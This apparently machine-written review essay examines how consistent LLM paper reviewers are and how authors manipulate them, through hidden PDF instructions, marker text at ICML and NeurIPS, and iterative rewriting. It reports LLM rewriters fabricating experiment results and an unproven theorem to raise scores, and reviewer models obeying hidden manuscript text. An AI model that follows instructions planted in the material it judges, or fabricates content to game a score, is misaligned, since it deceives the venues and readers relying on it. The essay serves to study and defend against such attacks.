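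Newer models seem steadier. In *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?* (2026), Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland collected nearly 14,000 machine reviews of 200 ICLR papers, running each model ten times per paper under identical conditions. According to Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, the steadiest model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for only about a third. Depending on the model, scores stayed within one point across all ten runs for 91.5% to 100% of papers.

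Voss seems too harsh in treating the 56.5% as a failure at a reviewer's most basic task, because giving ten identical scores in a row is a demanding test. If every paper were equally easy to score, a model that did this for 56.5% of papers would have about a 94% chance of giving a paper its usual score on each run. The same arithmetic gives about 84% for the models in Review Arcade, whose three runs agreed for 59.5% of papers. So GPT-6-Sol is probably considerably steadier than those models, although its headline figure is lower. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different papers and rating scales.

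Leysen and colleagues had six AI reviewers read 150 submissions to ICLR 2027 twice each. The two ratings differed for 5% to 38% of papers, depending on the model and on whether it wrote a review before rating. Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed its rating for 6% of papers when it gave only a rating, and for at least 10% when it wrote a review first, as one would expect if the review's randomly chosen wording affects the rating.

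Consistency also depends on how a system combines its judgments. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open research problems, had two models grade the agents' submissions four times. GPT-6-Astra gave 86.5% of submissions the same overall grade every time, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet Opus was slightly more consistent on the individual criteria. The overall grade depended on gates that required every criterion to pass, so one different answer could change the grade. A venue that rejected papers for failing any one item on a long checklist would have the same problem.

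### New prompts, new models and new versions

In Review Arcade, the average error against human scores varied by up to about 0.25 points between prompts, more than ten times the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt. GPT-5.4-mini's scores for accepted papers differed from human scores by 0.58 points with its best prompt and by 0.88 on average across all five prompts. No prompt was best for every model, so a venue can't simply adopt one that worked elsewhere.

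Small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's verdict on the same paper. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had twenty recent models review ICLR 2027 submissions on the conference's 1-to-4 scale, where 3 and 4 favor acceptance. The prompt included one sentence warning that most submissions are not accepted and that the model should neither inflate nor deflate its scores. When Guo removed this sentence for four of the models, the share of papers rated 3 or 4 rose by 8 to 21 percentage points. Instructions added by the software that runs a model can also matter. Claude Opus 4.6 ran inside a program that adds its own standing instructions, and when Guo replaced these with a single line, the model's share of favorable ratings fell from 82% to 57%. The same change did not alter any of Claude Opus 5.5's ratings. These tests used only 22 to 24 papers per model.

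The choice of model has a larger effect. In the study by Leysen and colleagues, Claude Haiku 5.5 rated 7% of the 150 papers "weak accept" or higher, while Jev and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 99% of the same papers. Rejecting a fixed share of papers would correct for this, but the models also disagreed about which papers were better. Rank correlations between models ranged from 0.15 to 0.66.

A venue's model may also change without the venue choosing it, because providers replace their models every few months. Guo compared successive versions on identical papers with an identical prompt. On 183 randomly drawn submissions, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gave 62% of papers a favorable rating of 3 or 4. Opus 5.5, released in September, gave 10% a favorable rating. Ninety-five papers moved from favorable to unfavorable, and none moved the other way. Between two versions of Google's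 Gemini, the favorable share fell from 68% to 15% on 60 papers. When Guo reran the same version on those 60 papers, between one and five switched between favorable and unfavorable.

At those rates, a venue with 20,000 submissions that flagged every paper rated below 3 would flag about 7,600 with Opus 4.6 and 18,000 with the newer Opus 5.5. Neither version matches the human reviewers, who gave a 3 or 4 in about 24% of all initial ICLR 2027 reviews. Telling the models that ICLR accepts about 30% of papers did not help: on the small sample, the share of papers rated 3 or 4 stayed at 12% with Opus 5.5 and rose to 92% with Opus 4.6. OpenAI's models changed less between generations, staying between 0% and 29% in every generation Guo tested.

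Part of the drop comes from the content of the newer model's critiques, not just from harsher scoring. Guo removed the scores from the two Opus versions' critiques and had each version rate both sets. Replacing the older critiques with the newer ones lowered the share of favorable ratings by 35 points on average. After another model rewrote the critiques in neutral language, those from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. A third model checked a sample of these weaknesses against the papers and found that the text supported 83% of those listed by the newer version and 87% of those listed by the older one. The newer version therefore seems to find more real faults, but using a cutoff chosen for the older version would cause mass rejection.

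Updating the model changes the order of the papers less than it changes their scores. Guo also asked each model for a paper's percentile rank among all submissions. On 57 papers, the percentiles from Opus 4.6 and 5.5 had a correlation of 0.73, while two runs of a single version reached 0.87 or 0.94 on the smaller sample. When each version picked its top 30% by percentile, the two versions agreed on an average of 46.5 of 56 papers. Using their raw ratings, they agreed on only 32, no better than chance.

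Guo concludes that venues should fix the model version and check any cutoff against recent human decisions before using it with a new version. Venues would have to repeat this check regularly, because an annual conference could rarely count on having the same model two years running. Anthropic, for example, released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026.

### The chance that a verdict flips

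A standard deviation of 2.8 sounds small on a 100-point scale, but AIPR uses little of that scale. The second and third score bands in the 300-paper test are each only three points wide, yet ICLR had rejected 77% of the papers in one and 45% in the other. A shift of three points would move a paper from one band to the next. AIPR's own deviation of 0.7 would usually leave it where it was. (The bands come from the smaller model and the deviations from the larger one, so this assumes that the two are about equally steady.)

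For a single paper, what matters is how far its usual score lies from the threshold, measured in standard deviations. Suppose repeated scores of a paper follow a bell curve around a long-run average *m* with standard deviation *s*, and the paper passes if its score is above the threshold *T*. Then

chance of passing = 1 − Φ((T − m) ÷ s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its center. With a threshold of 63.5, just above AIPR's lowest band, a paper that averages 62 is 1.5 points short. If the deviation is 2.8, that is 0.54 standard deviations, and the paper passes about 30% of the time. If the deviation is 0.7, it is 2.1 standard deviations, and the paper passes about 2% of the time.

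| Long-run average | One try, deviation 2.8 | Three tries, deviation 2.8 | One try, deviation 0.7 | Three tries, deviation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 43% | 81% | 24% | 56% |
| 62 | 30% | 65% | 2% | 5% |
| 60 | 11% | 28% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 58 | 2% | 7% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 55 | 0.1% | 0.4% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

A paper that averages 55 almost never passes, even with the noisier screen, which is reassuring about clear rejections if they really score that far below the threshold. If the true deviations are the larger ones estimated above, a paper that averages 62 would pass about 36% of the time with the short prompt's noise and 7% with AIPR's, and a paper that averages 55 would pass about 2% of the time with the short prompt's.

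The same arithmetic applies above the threshold, where a flip means a possible false rejection. A paper that averages 65 fails 30% of the time if the deviation is 2.8. In the AIPR test, 52 of the 300 papers scored between 64 and 66. If those scores were the papers' true averages and were spread evenly across 64, 65 and 66, another run would reject about 16 of the papers with a deviation of 2.8 and about 4 with a deviation of 0.7. ICLR had accepted 12 of the 52, so the noisier screen might wrongly reject three or four good papers, in addition to the six already in the lowest band.

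The 2.8 columns show how AIPR would behave if it were as noisy as the short prompt, but the short prompt itself could perform differently as a screen because its scores are probably more spread out. With a fixed cutoff at 60, the short prompt reached 72% balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of accepted and rejected papers that it classified correctly. AIPR, whose scores cluster above that cutoff, reached 51%, hardly better than guessing. If one system's scores are spread four times as widely as another's, it can have four times the noise without flipping more verdicts. AIPR's practical advantage may therefore be smaller than the noise figures of 0.7 and 2.8 suggest.

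### What resubmission adds

Authors often send a rejected paper to another conference within months. If the chance of passing is *p* on each try and the tries are independent, the chance of passing at least once in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the paper that averages 62, with a deviation of 2.8, the chance of failing three times is about 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70, or 35%. It therefore has a 65% chance of passing at least once in three unchanged submissions.

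Submitting a paper three times effectively lowers the threshold. With a deviation of 2.8, a paper needs an average of about 61.2 to have an even chance of passing at least once in three tries, 2.3 points less than on a single try. With a deviation of 0.7, the difference is about 0.6 points. Averaging several runs at each venue would shrink the deviation and reduce this advantage.

Resubmission also helps papers that deserve to pass. A paper that averages 65 has less than a 3% chance of failing three times in a row, even with the noisier screen. Its authors may still lose most of a year, which can matter a lot to a doctoral student.

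As a baseline for their rewriting experiments, Hatzel and colleagues had Qwen3.6-35B score unedited papers repeatedly and compared the first score with the last. The last score was higher for 27% of papers, lower for 28% and the same for the rest. An author who resubmitted an unchanged paper to this model would have had a better than one-in-four chance of a higher score, though not every increase would have changed the verdict.

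The formula applies if every venue uses the same model and prompt, because the paper then keeps the same long-run average score and only the random draw changes between tries. If the next venue uses a different model, the paper gets a new average, which could be well above or below that venue's threshold. Models disagree so much about which papers are better that moving to another venue may change a paper's chances more than rerunning the same model would.

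### Steady scores can still be wrong

A fair screen must be repeatable, but repeatability is weak evidence that the verdict is right. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 graded 15 handwritten university exams twice, in separate sessions. The two sets of grades agreed almost perfectly, with a coefficient of 0.96 out of 1. Both were higher overall than the human grader's marks, and a third run would probably have been higher by a similar amount.

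A model can be consistent simply by giving every paper the same score. Guo found that GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each rated 23 of 24 ICLR 2027 submissions a 2. They also gave a 1 or 2 in 34 of 40 reviews of papers that had won awards at major conferences. Their ratings separated accepted from rejected ICLR 2026 papers no better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.51. Their percentiles for the same papers did better, at 0.66 and 0.72, so the models had some information about quality that was lost on the four-point scale.

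The results in Review Arcade show a similar pattern. Of the four models that Hatzel and colleagues ran repeatedly, Llama was the most consistent but had the lowest average correlation with human scores, at 0.18. Qwen was the least consistent and had the highest, at 0.28. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but a venue choosing among them by repeatability alone would have picked the one that agreed least with human scores.

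Low noise also makes a screen repeat its mistakes. AIPR gave 77 points to the rejected paper on circuit design. Even with a threshold as high as 70.5, that paper would pass every time, because its score is more than nine of AIPR's reported standard deviations above the threshold. Similarly, if AIPR underrated a good paper and gave it an average of 60, it would reject the paper on every submission, while a noisy screen would let it through about once in nine tries.

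## Hidden instructions to the machine reviewer

The errors described so far happen even when authors don't try to influence the machine reviewer, but some authors do. The most direct method is prompt injection, in which an author places text in a manuscript to instruct the machine reviewer instead of informing a reader. If it works, a paper that deserves rejection goes on to human review, and enough such papers would make the first pass pointless.

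### Why a model can follow text in a paper

When a venue asks an LLM to assess a paper, the model receives the venue's instructions and the paper in one stream of text. Developers train their models to give the venue's part more weight, but a model can't reliably tell an instruction from the material it is supposed to judge. A sentence in the paper that reads like part of the rubric can therefore change the review. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) classes this as indirect injection, because authors can't edit the venue's instructions and can only influence the model through the paper they submit.

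Human readers may never see the hidden instructions. A PDF contains both characters and directions for drawing them on the page, and the two don't have to match. People see the drawn page, while many programs read the characters. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hidden instructions in PDFs, traces the attack to this difference.

Whether hidden text reaches the model depends on how the system reads the file. In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used software that extracts the characters, and they point out that a system working only from page images would not receive the hidden text. Many systems don't rely only on page images. AIPR, for example, uploads the PDF directly, so the model provider's software determines what the model receives.

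### From a demonstration to real manuscripts

In an early demonstration, Ye, Pang and colleagues (*Are We There Yet?*, 2024) added hidden text to papers submitted to ICLR 2024 and ran them through three reviewing systems. For the main system, they trained another model on real reviews to estimate the rating each machine review implied. The hidden text raised that system's average rating from about 5.3 out of 10, which is borderline, to 8.0. It raised the other two systems' averages from 3.4 to 6.3 and from 5.8 to 7.3.

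The content of the reviews changed even more. Before the manipulation, human reviewers had also raised 53% of the points in the main system's reviews. Afterwards, that share was 16%, and the reviews repeated more than 90% of the points in the hidden text. Ye and colleagues note that agreement with human reviewers fell further for rejected and withdrawn papers than for accepted ones. However, this is only because it started higher for those papers, since it fell to about 16% for both groups. The researchers did not test whether any paper's verdict changed.

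In mid-2025, people found hidden instructions in real manuscripts. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, cite a report in *Nature* that scholars from 14 institutions had put such instructions into 17 computer-science preprints. A separate search found 18. These counts are minimums, since a targeted search finds only the kinds of text it looks for. According to Baumann and colleagues, most conferences now forbid hidden instructions and desk-reject papers that contain them. ICLR 2026 classed them as research misconduct.

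### How far the scores move

Zhou and colleagues randomly selected 100 ICLR 2025 submissions and had five models review each one three times, with and without hidden text. They took four fixed instructions from real manuscripts. The most effective instruction for each model raised the average score by 1.2 points out of 10 for GPT-5, 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.8 for DeepSeek. An author who had to guess which one to use might gain much less, because the least effective instruction barely changed the scores from GPT-5 and Gemini.

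Attacks worked better when an automated attacker could revise the text up to three times after seeing the model's reviews. Average scores then came close to 10 for Gemini and DeepSeek and reached 7.0 for GPT-5. These averages use the best score from each series of attempts, so they slightly overstate the attack's success. An author may not need access to the venue's model to tune the text. Text tuned against Gemini raised GPT-5's scores by about one point, although text tuned against DeepSeek raised them by only 0.15.

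The most worrying result for a first pass is that Gemini and DeepSeek gave manipulated papers scores close to 10 whatever their human rating. Papers that human reviewers had rated poorly therefore gained the most and ended up level with strong ones, so flagging the lowest-scoring fifth would not catch them. Zhou and colleagues measured scores, not verdicts, but a screen could hardly reject a paper with a score near 10. Making the model less random did not help either. At a temperature of zero, DeepSeek gave a perfect score to all the manipulated papers in a sample of 50.

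Li, Xiong and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of models, using the 898 papers and 12 models from the benchmark described earlier. They added one hidden instruction to each paper and checked whether papers that the model had scored below 8 when unaltered then reached 8. This measure is close to a verdict but not equivalent to one. The model had rated these papers low by its own standard, but human reviewers had accepted many of them. The table gives results for seven of the models on about 300 papers from ICLR 2025.

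| Model | Share of papers below 8 when unaltered | Share of those that reached 8 with hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 63% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 0.4% |

The rows are hard to compare because the models differ in how often they score papers below 8. The Gemini models scored only about one paper in seven below 8, so their low group of about 40 papers is roughly the group that a first pass would flag. Nearly two thirds of those papers rose to 8 or higher after manipulation. GPT-5.4 scored almost every paper below 8, so a manipulated paper could rise out of the model's lowest fifth and still score well below 8.

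Even so, GPT-5.4 seems to have resisted the hidden instruction well. Its score rose for only 7% of papers in the low group, and GPT-5.4-mini's rose for 9%. The repeated runs in the previous section showed that scores can rise that often by chance. This is encouraging for AIPR, which uses these two models. But the result is for one instruction, and on papers from NeurIPS 2022, GPT-5.4-mini's score rose for 22%.

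Newer models are not always more resistant. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from May 2026, did no better than a Gemini model from the previous year. The age of the papers also mattered, for unclear reasons. GPT-4o-mini raised 94% of its low group from NeurIPS 2022 to at least 8, compared with 26% for ICLR 2025. In further tests with Gemini 3 Flash, the instruction's wording mattered most and its position also mattered, but repeating it brought no consistent gain. None of these tests includes the GPT-6 or Claude 5.5 models, which a venue might well choose now.

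In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo and colleagues added manipulative text to 50 papers, all of them rejected and most originally submitted to ICLR 2025, and gave them to four reviewing systems. Among the three systems that produce their own scores, the average rose by 1.3 points for AI Reviewer, 0.4 for AgentReview and 0.3 for MLR, the team's own system. AgentReview's small rise may be weak evidence that it resists manipulation, because it gives nearly every paper a score between 4 and 6.

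The small rise in MLR's average score is also misleading. In 8 of the 50 cases, MLR flagged the manipulative text, usually as a serious ethical violation. If it gave those eight papers a 2, the other 42 must have averaged about 7.6, more than a point above the average for the unaltered papers. The spread of scores that Teo and colleagues report fits this pattern.

These studies report changes in scores but no verdicts. The unaltered papers already averaged between 5.7 and 6.7, so with a pass mark of 6 many would have passed without any manipulation. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether hidden text can get a paper through that should clearly be rejected. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would start with such papers, confirm that the screen rejects them too, and count how many pass once hidden text is added.

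### Influence without an instruction

Text can change a score without instructing the model to do anything. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 score 100 ICLR 2025 papers from 0 to 10, with 25 papers from each decision tier, including rejections. None of their four tests hid an instruction in the manuscript. In one, naming a lesser-known institution as the paper's source lowered the score by 0.72 points on average, and naming a world-leading lab raised it by 0.25. In another, answering the model's criticisms with a confident reply that contained no new evidence raised the score by 0.53.

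Wang and colleagues also gave the models slanted summaries of related work, which moved the average score by about 0.3 points at most. In the remaining test, they changed how boldly the papers' claims were worded. They say the effects appeared at every level of quality, including among rejected papers, but they measured only scores, not whether any paper would have crossed a pass mark.

These shifts are smaller than those from a successful injection but harder to block, because there are no instructions for a filter to detect. AIPR and the AAAI-26 pilot both search for related work, so text from outside the manuscript can also reach their models. Venues can at least prevent the effect of institutional prestige by removing authors' names and affiliations before the model reads the paper.

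### Marker text at ICML and NeurIPS

The largest result from outside the laboratory comes from ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with 24,661 submissions, where the organizers themselves used hidden instructions. The conference barred some reviewers from using LLMs and allowed others limited use. To enforce the ban, the organizers hid text in the PDF of every submission, instructing any LLM that read it to include two particular phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so an honest reviewer had almost no chance of using both by accident.

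The organizers found the phrases in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, written by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use an LLM. A person checked every case. ICML then rejected 497 papers whose authors had named one of these people to meet the conference's requirement that submitters provide a reviewer.

In hundreds of cases, an LLM followed manuscript text that its user had probably never noticed. The 795 reviews can't show how often this happens, because a review looks like any other if the model ignores the text or the reviewer rewrites the output. The best evidence of the rate comes from the organizers' trials shortly before the submission deadline, in which most models followed the hidden text more than 80% of the time.

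*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the marker text missed a good deal of LLM use. In an anonymous post-conference survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM anyway. Before the conference, 2,726 reviewers had said they preferred to work under the ban. If all of them did, the 506 who were caught made up at most 19% of the reviewers under the ban. The real share must be lower, because some of the 8,387 reviewers who would accept either policy were under the ban too. Models may still have followed the text, since a reviewer who asks a chatbot to explain a proof and then writes the review alone would never trigger the marker.

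The 80% figure probably overstates the danger to a well-built first pass. Including two phrases in a review is a harmless request, and a model trained to resist manipulation would probably not refuse it. A request for a high score is more suspicious, and GPT-5.4 hardly ever gave one in the benchmark by Li and colleagues. Reviewers were also using whatever chatbot they had, presumably with no defenses against hidden instructions. Still, the episode shows that hidden text survives an ordinary upload and can influence the resulting review.

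NeurIPS 2026 used a similar method, which led to at least one mistaken rejection. The Scientist (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, converted a paper he was reviewing to another format, which made the hidden text visible. He assumed the authors had put it there and rejected the paper. He reversed the rejection only after finding similar text in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss it online. Auer suspects other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason.

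The NeurIPS organizers say they have told every reviewer who noticed the text not to penalize individual papers. That instruction doesn't reach reviewers who notice the text but never ask about it. Auer also objects that the method treats reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, calls the method viable and told the outlet that researchers there overwhelmingly supported it.

The same confusion could arise in an automated first pass. If a conference adds marker text to submissions and then screens the marked files, the screen may flag honest authors for manipulation. A conference that does both should screen the original upload and keep it as proof of who added what.

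### Cleaning the file

The earliest way to catch hidden text is to compare the text a program extracts from the file with the text a person would see, and flag any difference. *CrackedPDFs* argues for checking at this stage because many defenses inspect the text only after extraction, when the evidence of how the author hid it may be gone. Boos (2026), in *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences*, proposes automatically removing known kinds of invisible text and sending other mismatches to a person, but gives no measurements of how well this works.

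Some papers without hidden instructions will fail such a comparison, since equations and tables often convert badly. A mismatch therefore justifies having someone look at the file, but not rejecting the paper. Papers about prompt injection often quote suspicious phrases openly. A phrase search would flag these quotations, but the comparison would not, because the same words appear in both versions.

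Another approach is to have a model look for the hidden instructions. Zhou and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek, using hidden text that had raised the average score it gave 100 papers from 7.06 to 10.

| Defense | Papers detected | Average score | More than 1.5 points too high | More than 1.5 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model detects and scores together | 99 | 7.27 | 25 | 17 |
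| Detect, remove the text, then score | 88 | 7.38 | 12 | 0 |
| The same, with the detector told it is a reviewer | 97 | 7.14 | 3 | 0 |
| Detect and score together, against text written to evade detection | 24 | 8.11 | 30 | 1 |

The first row shows why a good average can mislead. When one model did both jobs, the average returned almost to normal, but 42 papers still had scores that were much too high or too low. Removing the text before a separate scoring step worked much better. It also avoided marking papers down for the manipulation, which matters if someone other than the authors might have added the text.

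Detection fell to 24% when the attacker wrote the text to evade it, and nine of the undetected papers got perfect scores. The defense still helped, as the average score rose by about one point instead of nearly three, probably because text written not to look like an instruction is also less effective as one. Zhou and colleagues tried the evasive text only against the combined version, so it is unclear whether separate cleaning would resist it better.

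All 100 papers in each of these tests contained hidden text, so the tests could not measure the false alarm rate. At a real conference, most papers would be clean. If 100 of 20,000 submissions contained hidden text, a detector that caught 97% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean papers would flag 97 papers with hidden text and 199 without it. A person would have to check every flagged paper, as at ICML.

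### Instructing and isolating the judge

A venue can also tell the model to treat the manuscript as data and never as instructions. Boos includes this as a second layer after cleaning, again without measurements. The combined defense in the first row of the table paired a similar warning with detection, so its results don't show the effect of the warning alone. The warning's weakness is that it reaches the model in the same stream of text as the manuscript. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* describes a stronger approach, StruQ, which builds the separation between trusted instructions and supplied content into the system, but notes that most such defenses were designed for other kinds of outside text, not submitted papers.

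Another option is to have one or more models read the paper and write reviews, and a different model give the score after reading only the reviews. AI Reviewer in the *Beyond Imitation* test works roughly this way. Teo and colleagues suggest that this arrangement may explain why its written reviews became only slightly more favorable. An outside model estimated the increase at 0.7 points, compared with 2.4 for the simplest system.

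But AI Reviewer's overall score rose by 1.3 points, the most of the three systems that give one. A judge that never sees the hidden text still reads reviews by models that did. If those reviews leave out the paper's faults, the judge can't lower the score for them. The arrangement would probably work better if the first models only extracted facts, such as the dataset size or the comparisons the authors ran, and left every evaluation to the judge.

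### Rejecting offenders

The usual penalty is desk rejection, which does little to deter authors whose papers reviewers would clearly reject, and those are the cases that matter most here. These authors lose almost nothing if they are caught hiding instructions, whereas authors with a good paper risk losing a likely acceptance. A penalty that follows the authors, such as a one-year ban on submitting or a report to their university, would give them more to lose. It would also make a false accusation much more damaging, so the venue would need firm proof that the authors added the text.

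Penalties and file checks both depend on the text being hidden or plainly improper. Neither applies to an author who has an LLM reword the visible paper to make it more appealing. Baumann and colleagues point out that this breaks no current conference policy.

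## Rewriting a paper to raise its score

Rewriting is harder to rule out than hidden text because nothing in the finished paper looks improper. The venue sees only the final version and can't tell what the authors changed or why. Conferences also permit authors to use LLMs. ICML's 2026 call for papers, which Baumann and colleagues quote, allows them to assist with writing and research but makes prompt injection grounds for desk rejection.

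A rule against rewriting would be hard even to word. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* that the same edit can clarify a paper's contribution or exaggerate it. Which it does depends on the underlying research, so a program that inspects only the text can't distinguish the two.

They therefore propose a test for the machine reviewer. Its scores should not systematically rise when a paper's presentation changes but its scientific content stays the same, though they may vary randomly between runs. A machine reviewer would need to pass this test before a venue relied on it, but passing would not be enough, because a reviewer that gave every paper the same score would pass too.

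Some increase in score is legitimate, because clarity is one of the criteria reviewers rate. But it should be small. Under AIPR's formula, a rewrite that raised the clarity score by 20 points would add only 1.7 points to the total. To gain much more than that, a paper would also have to score higher on criteria such as novelty or rigor, even though the research had not changed.

Early experiments made much smaller changes than a rewrite. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) altered characters, words or sentence style in ICLR papers and tested four models, including GPT-4o. Depending on the model and the type of change, the sum of eight scores rose by at least one point for 71% to 92% of papers. Chance alone could often have produced a rise that small in the total, since the search kept the best of dozens of attempts. The average rise was about 0.3 to 0.6 points per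 criterion.

### One automatic rewrite

Baumann and colleagues tested the easiest version of full rewriting. They gave an LLM a paper's source file and a machine review of it, and had it rewrite the paper in one pass to score higher. Nobody checked the result before the machine reviewer read the new PDF. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents.

The experiment used 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers. It tested 24 conditions, combining four sets of instructions, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewing models (the same two and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale across all conditions. The GPT reviewers tended to raise scores for the rewrites more than Claude did, which fits LLM reviewers' preference for text from similar models.

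The experiment had no control group of papers that were scored again without being rewritten. This matters less for the average gain than for a count of improved papers, because random variation should roughly cancel out over 60 papers not selected for their scores. The average gain is therefore probably real.

It is less clear that the gain came from presentation. Baumann and colleagues inspected five rewritten papers that had gained at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but in one paper the LLM added accuracy figures for an experiment nobody had run, and in another it added a theorem without a proof. Hatzel and colleagues object that the instructions did not limit the LLM to cosmetic edits and may have encouraged deeper ones. The 0.45-point gain therefore reflects both better presentation and made-up content. Conferences hold authors responsible for everything in their papers,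 so an author who submitted such a rewrite without reading it could be guilty of misconduct.

Yang and colleagues later reproduced the one-pass method on different papers for comparison. It raised scores by an average of 0.33 points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer and 0.25 with Sonnet 4.5. A single automatic rewrite thus seems to raise a paper's score by a quarter to half a point.

That would matter for a paper just below a cutoff, but the original experiment included few such papers. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the unaltered papers average scores above 6, on a scale where a 6 already leans toward acceptance. The results are therefore weak evidence about papers the models would have rejected.

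### Papers that were only scored again

Hatzel and colleagues ran a larger experiment with the control that the first one lacked, the repeated scoring of unedited papers described earlier. They put 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review through ten rounds of reviewing and editing. In each round, Qwen3.6-35B reviewed the paper, proposed one edit in response, and checked that the edit was of a permitted type before applying it. The researchers then compared each paper's last score with its first.

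The experiment used three sets of editing instructions. One allowed only cosmetic changes. Another, adapted from Baumann and colleagues, neither invited nor prohibited deeper changes. The third allowed anything that might get the paper accepted, including fabricated evidence. The table gives the share of papers whose scores rose or fell.

| Treatment | All papers: up / down | Rejected papers: up / down | Accepted papers: up / down |
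|---|---|---|---|
| Scored again, no edits | 27% / 28% | 26% / 29% | 28% / 28% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36% / 22% | 42% / 19% | 33% / 24% |
| Deeper changes neither invited nor prohibited | 31% / 25% | 28% / 26% | 32% / 25% |
| Fabrication allowed | 36% / 28% | 40% / 23% | 33% / 32% |

Cosmetic edits raised the scores of 36% of papers, but in the control, 27% of papers got a higher score with no edits. The effect of editing is therefore real but much smaller than the 36% figure suggests. Editing added about nine percentage points to the share of papers whose scores rose and took about six off the share whose scores fell.

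The effect was larger for papers that human reviewers had rejected. The percentages imply that scores rose for 139 of the 328 rejected papers after cosmetic editing, compared with 84 when the model rescored them unedited. Scores fell for 62 after editing, compared with 96 after rescoring alone. Rejected papers may have had more room to rise. They were also much shorter than the accepted ones, so some may have been less finished and easier to improve.

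A control is particularly useful for results about low-scoring papers. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports a success rate of about 38% from rewording only the abstracts of papers, and over 50% among papers whose first AI review had recommended rejection. Some of those papers presumably got that recommendation by bad luck and would have done better on a second reading without any rewording. The rejected papers in the ACL experiment don't have this problem, because humans had rejected them, and their scores did not rise when the model read them again.

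Even for rejected papers, cosmetic editing had a modest effect, with an average change of about a third of a standard deviation, conventionally between small and medium. In the percentages, a rise of half a point also counts the same as a rise of two points, and Hatzel and colleagues chose not to predict whether any paper would now be accepted. The same model edited and reviewed the papers, so an author who didn't know which model the venue used might gain less.

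The instructions adapted from Baumann and colleagues had no statistically significant effect. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, which came from rewriting the entire paper at once with a stronger model. Here, the model made one edit per round, and its instructions omitted the parts that could lead to substantive changes.

Allowing the model to fabricate raised scores less on average than cosmetic edits did, and the effect was significant only for rejected papers. This is surprising, since one would expect better results to raise scores more than better wording. The model mostly added descriptions of extra work that nobody had done, and rarely improved the existing numbers. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that its safety training limited what it fabricated, or that the additions contradicted the rest of the paper and the reviewer noticed.

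The second explanation would be encouraging because a first pass could then catch careless fabrication. But wholly invented results passed in the LLM-REVal experiment, so a first pass would probably still miss a paper that is false throughout but consistent.

### Rewriting in response to the reviewer

Yang and colleagues report the largest gains. Their program rewrote each paper for up to eight rounds, observed how the machine reviewer's ratings changed, and kept the best version. It could reword and reorganize the text, but not change the experiments, figures, equations, proofs or numbers. The researchers used more than 500 unpublished preprints posted up to April 2026, to reduce the chance that the reviewing models had been trained on them. Each model rated every version three times, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

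On average across the three models, 75.1% of papers gained at least one point out of ten, and the mean gain was 1.21 points. The last two columns of the table come from a separate check, in which the same models rated 64 papers that ICLR had accepted or rejected in 2024 and 2025.

| Reviewing model | Before | After | Gained at least 1 point | Average for rejected ICLR papers | Average for accepted ICLR papers |
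|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 87.0% | 5.14 | 6.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 79.8% | 5.37 | 6.31 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 58.4% | 5.26 | 6.43 |

Random variation can't explain gains of this size. When a model rated the same version three times, the standard deviation of its ratings averaged 0.28 for the noisiest model and 0.10 for the steadiest. By a rough calculation, keeping the best of eight versions would raise the score through noise alone by about a quarter of a point for the noisiest model and less for the others.

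Rewriting raised scores even when edits were not selected by the reviewer's reaction. On a subset of the papers, a simpler program made the same number of revisions from a fixed list of edits. Scores rose by 0.90 points with Sonnet 4 and 0.55 with Sonnet 4.5, more than half of the full method's gain on those papers. Authors who repeatedly ask a chatbot for feedback and revise accordingly might therefore raise their scores substantially without meaning to manipulate anyone.

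Another model compared the reviews before and after each round. The account of the paper's strengths became more favorable in 86% of rounds, while criticism eased in only 68% and became harsher in the rest. Criticism also became harsher in about one in six of the rounds where the overall score rose, which a venue that looked only at the score would miss. The listed weaknesses may therefore be harder to manipulate than the score.

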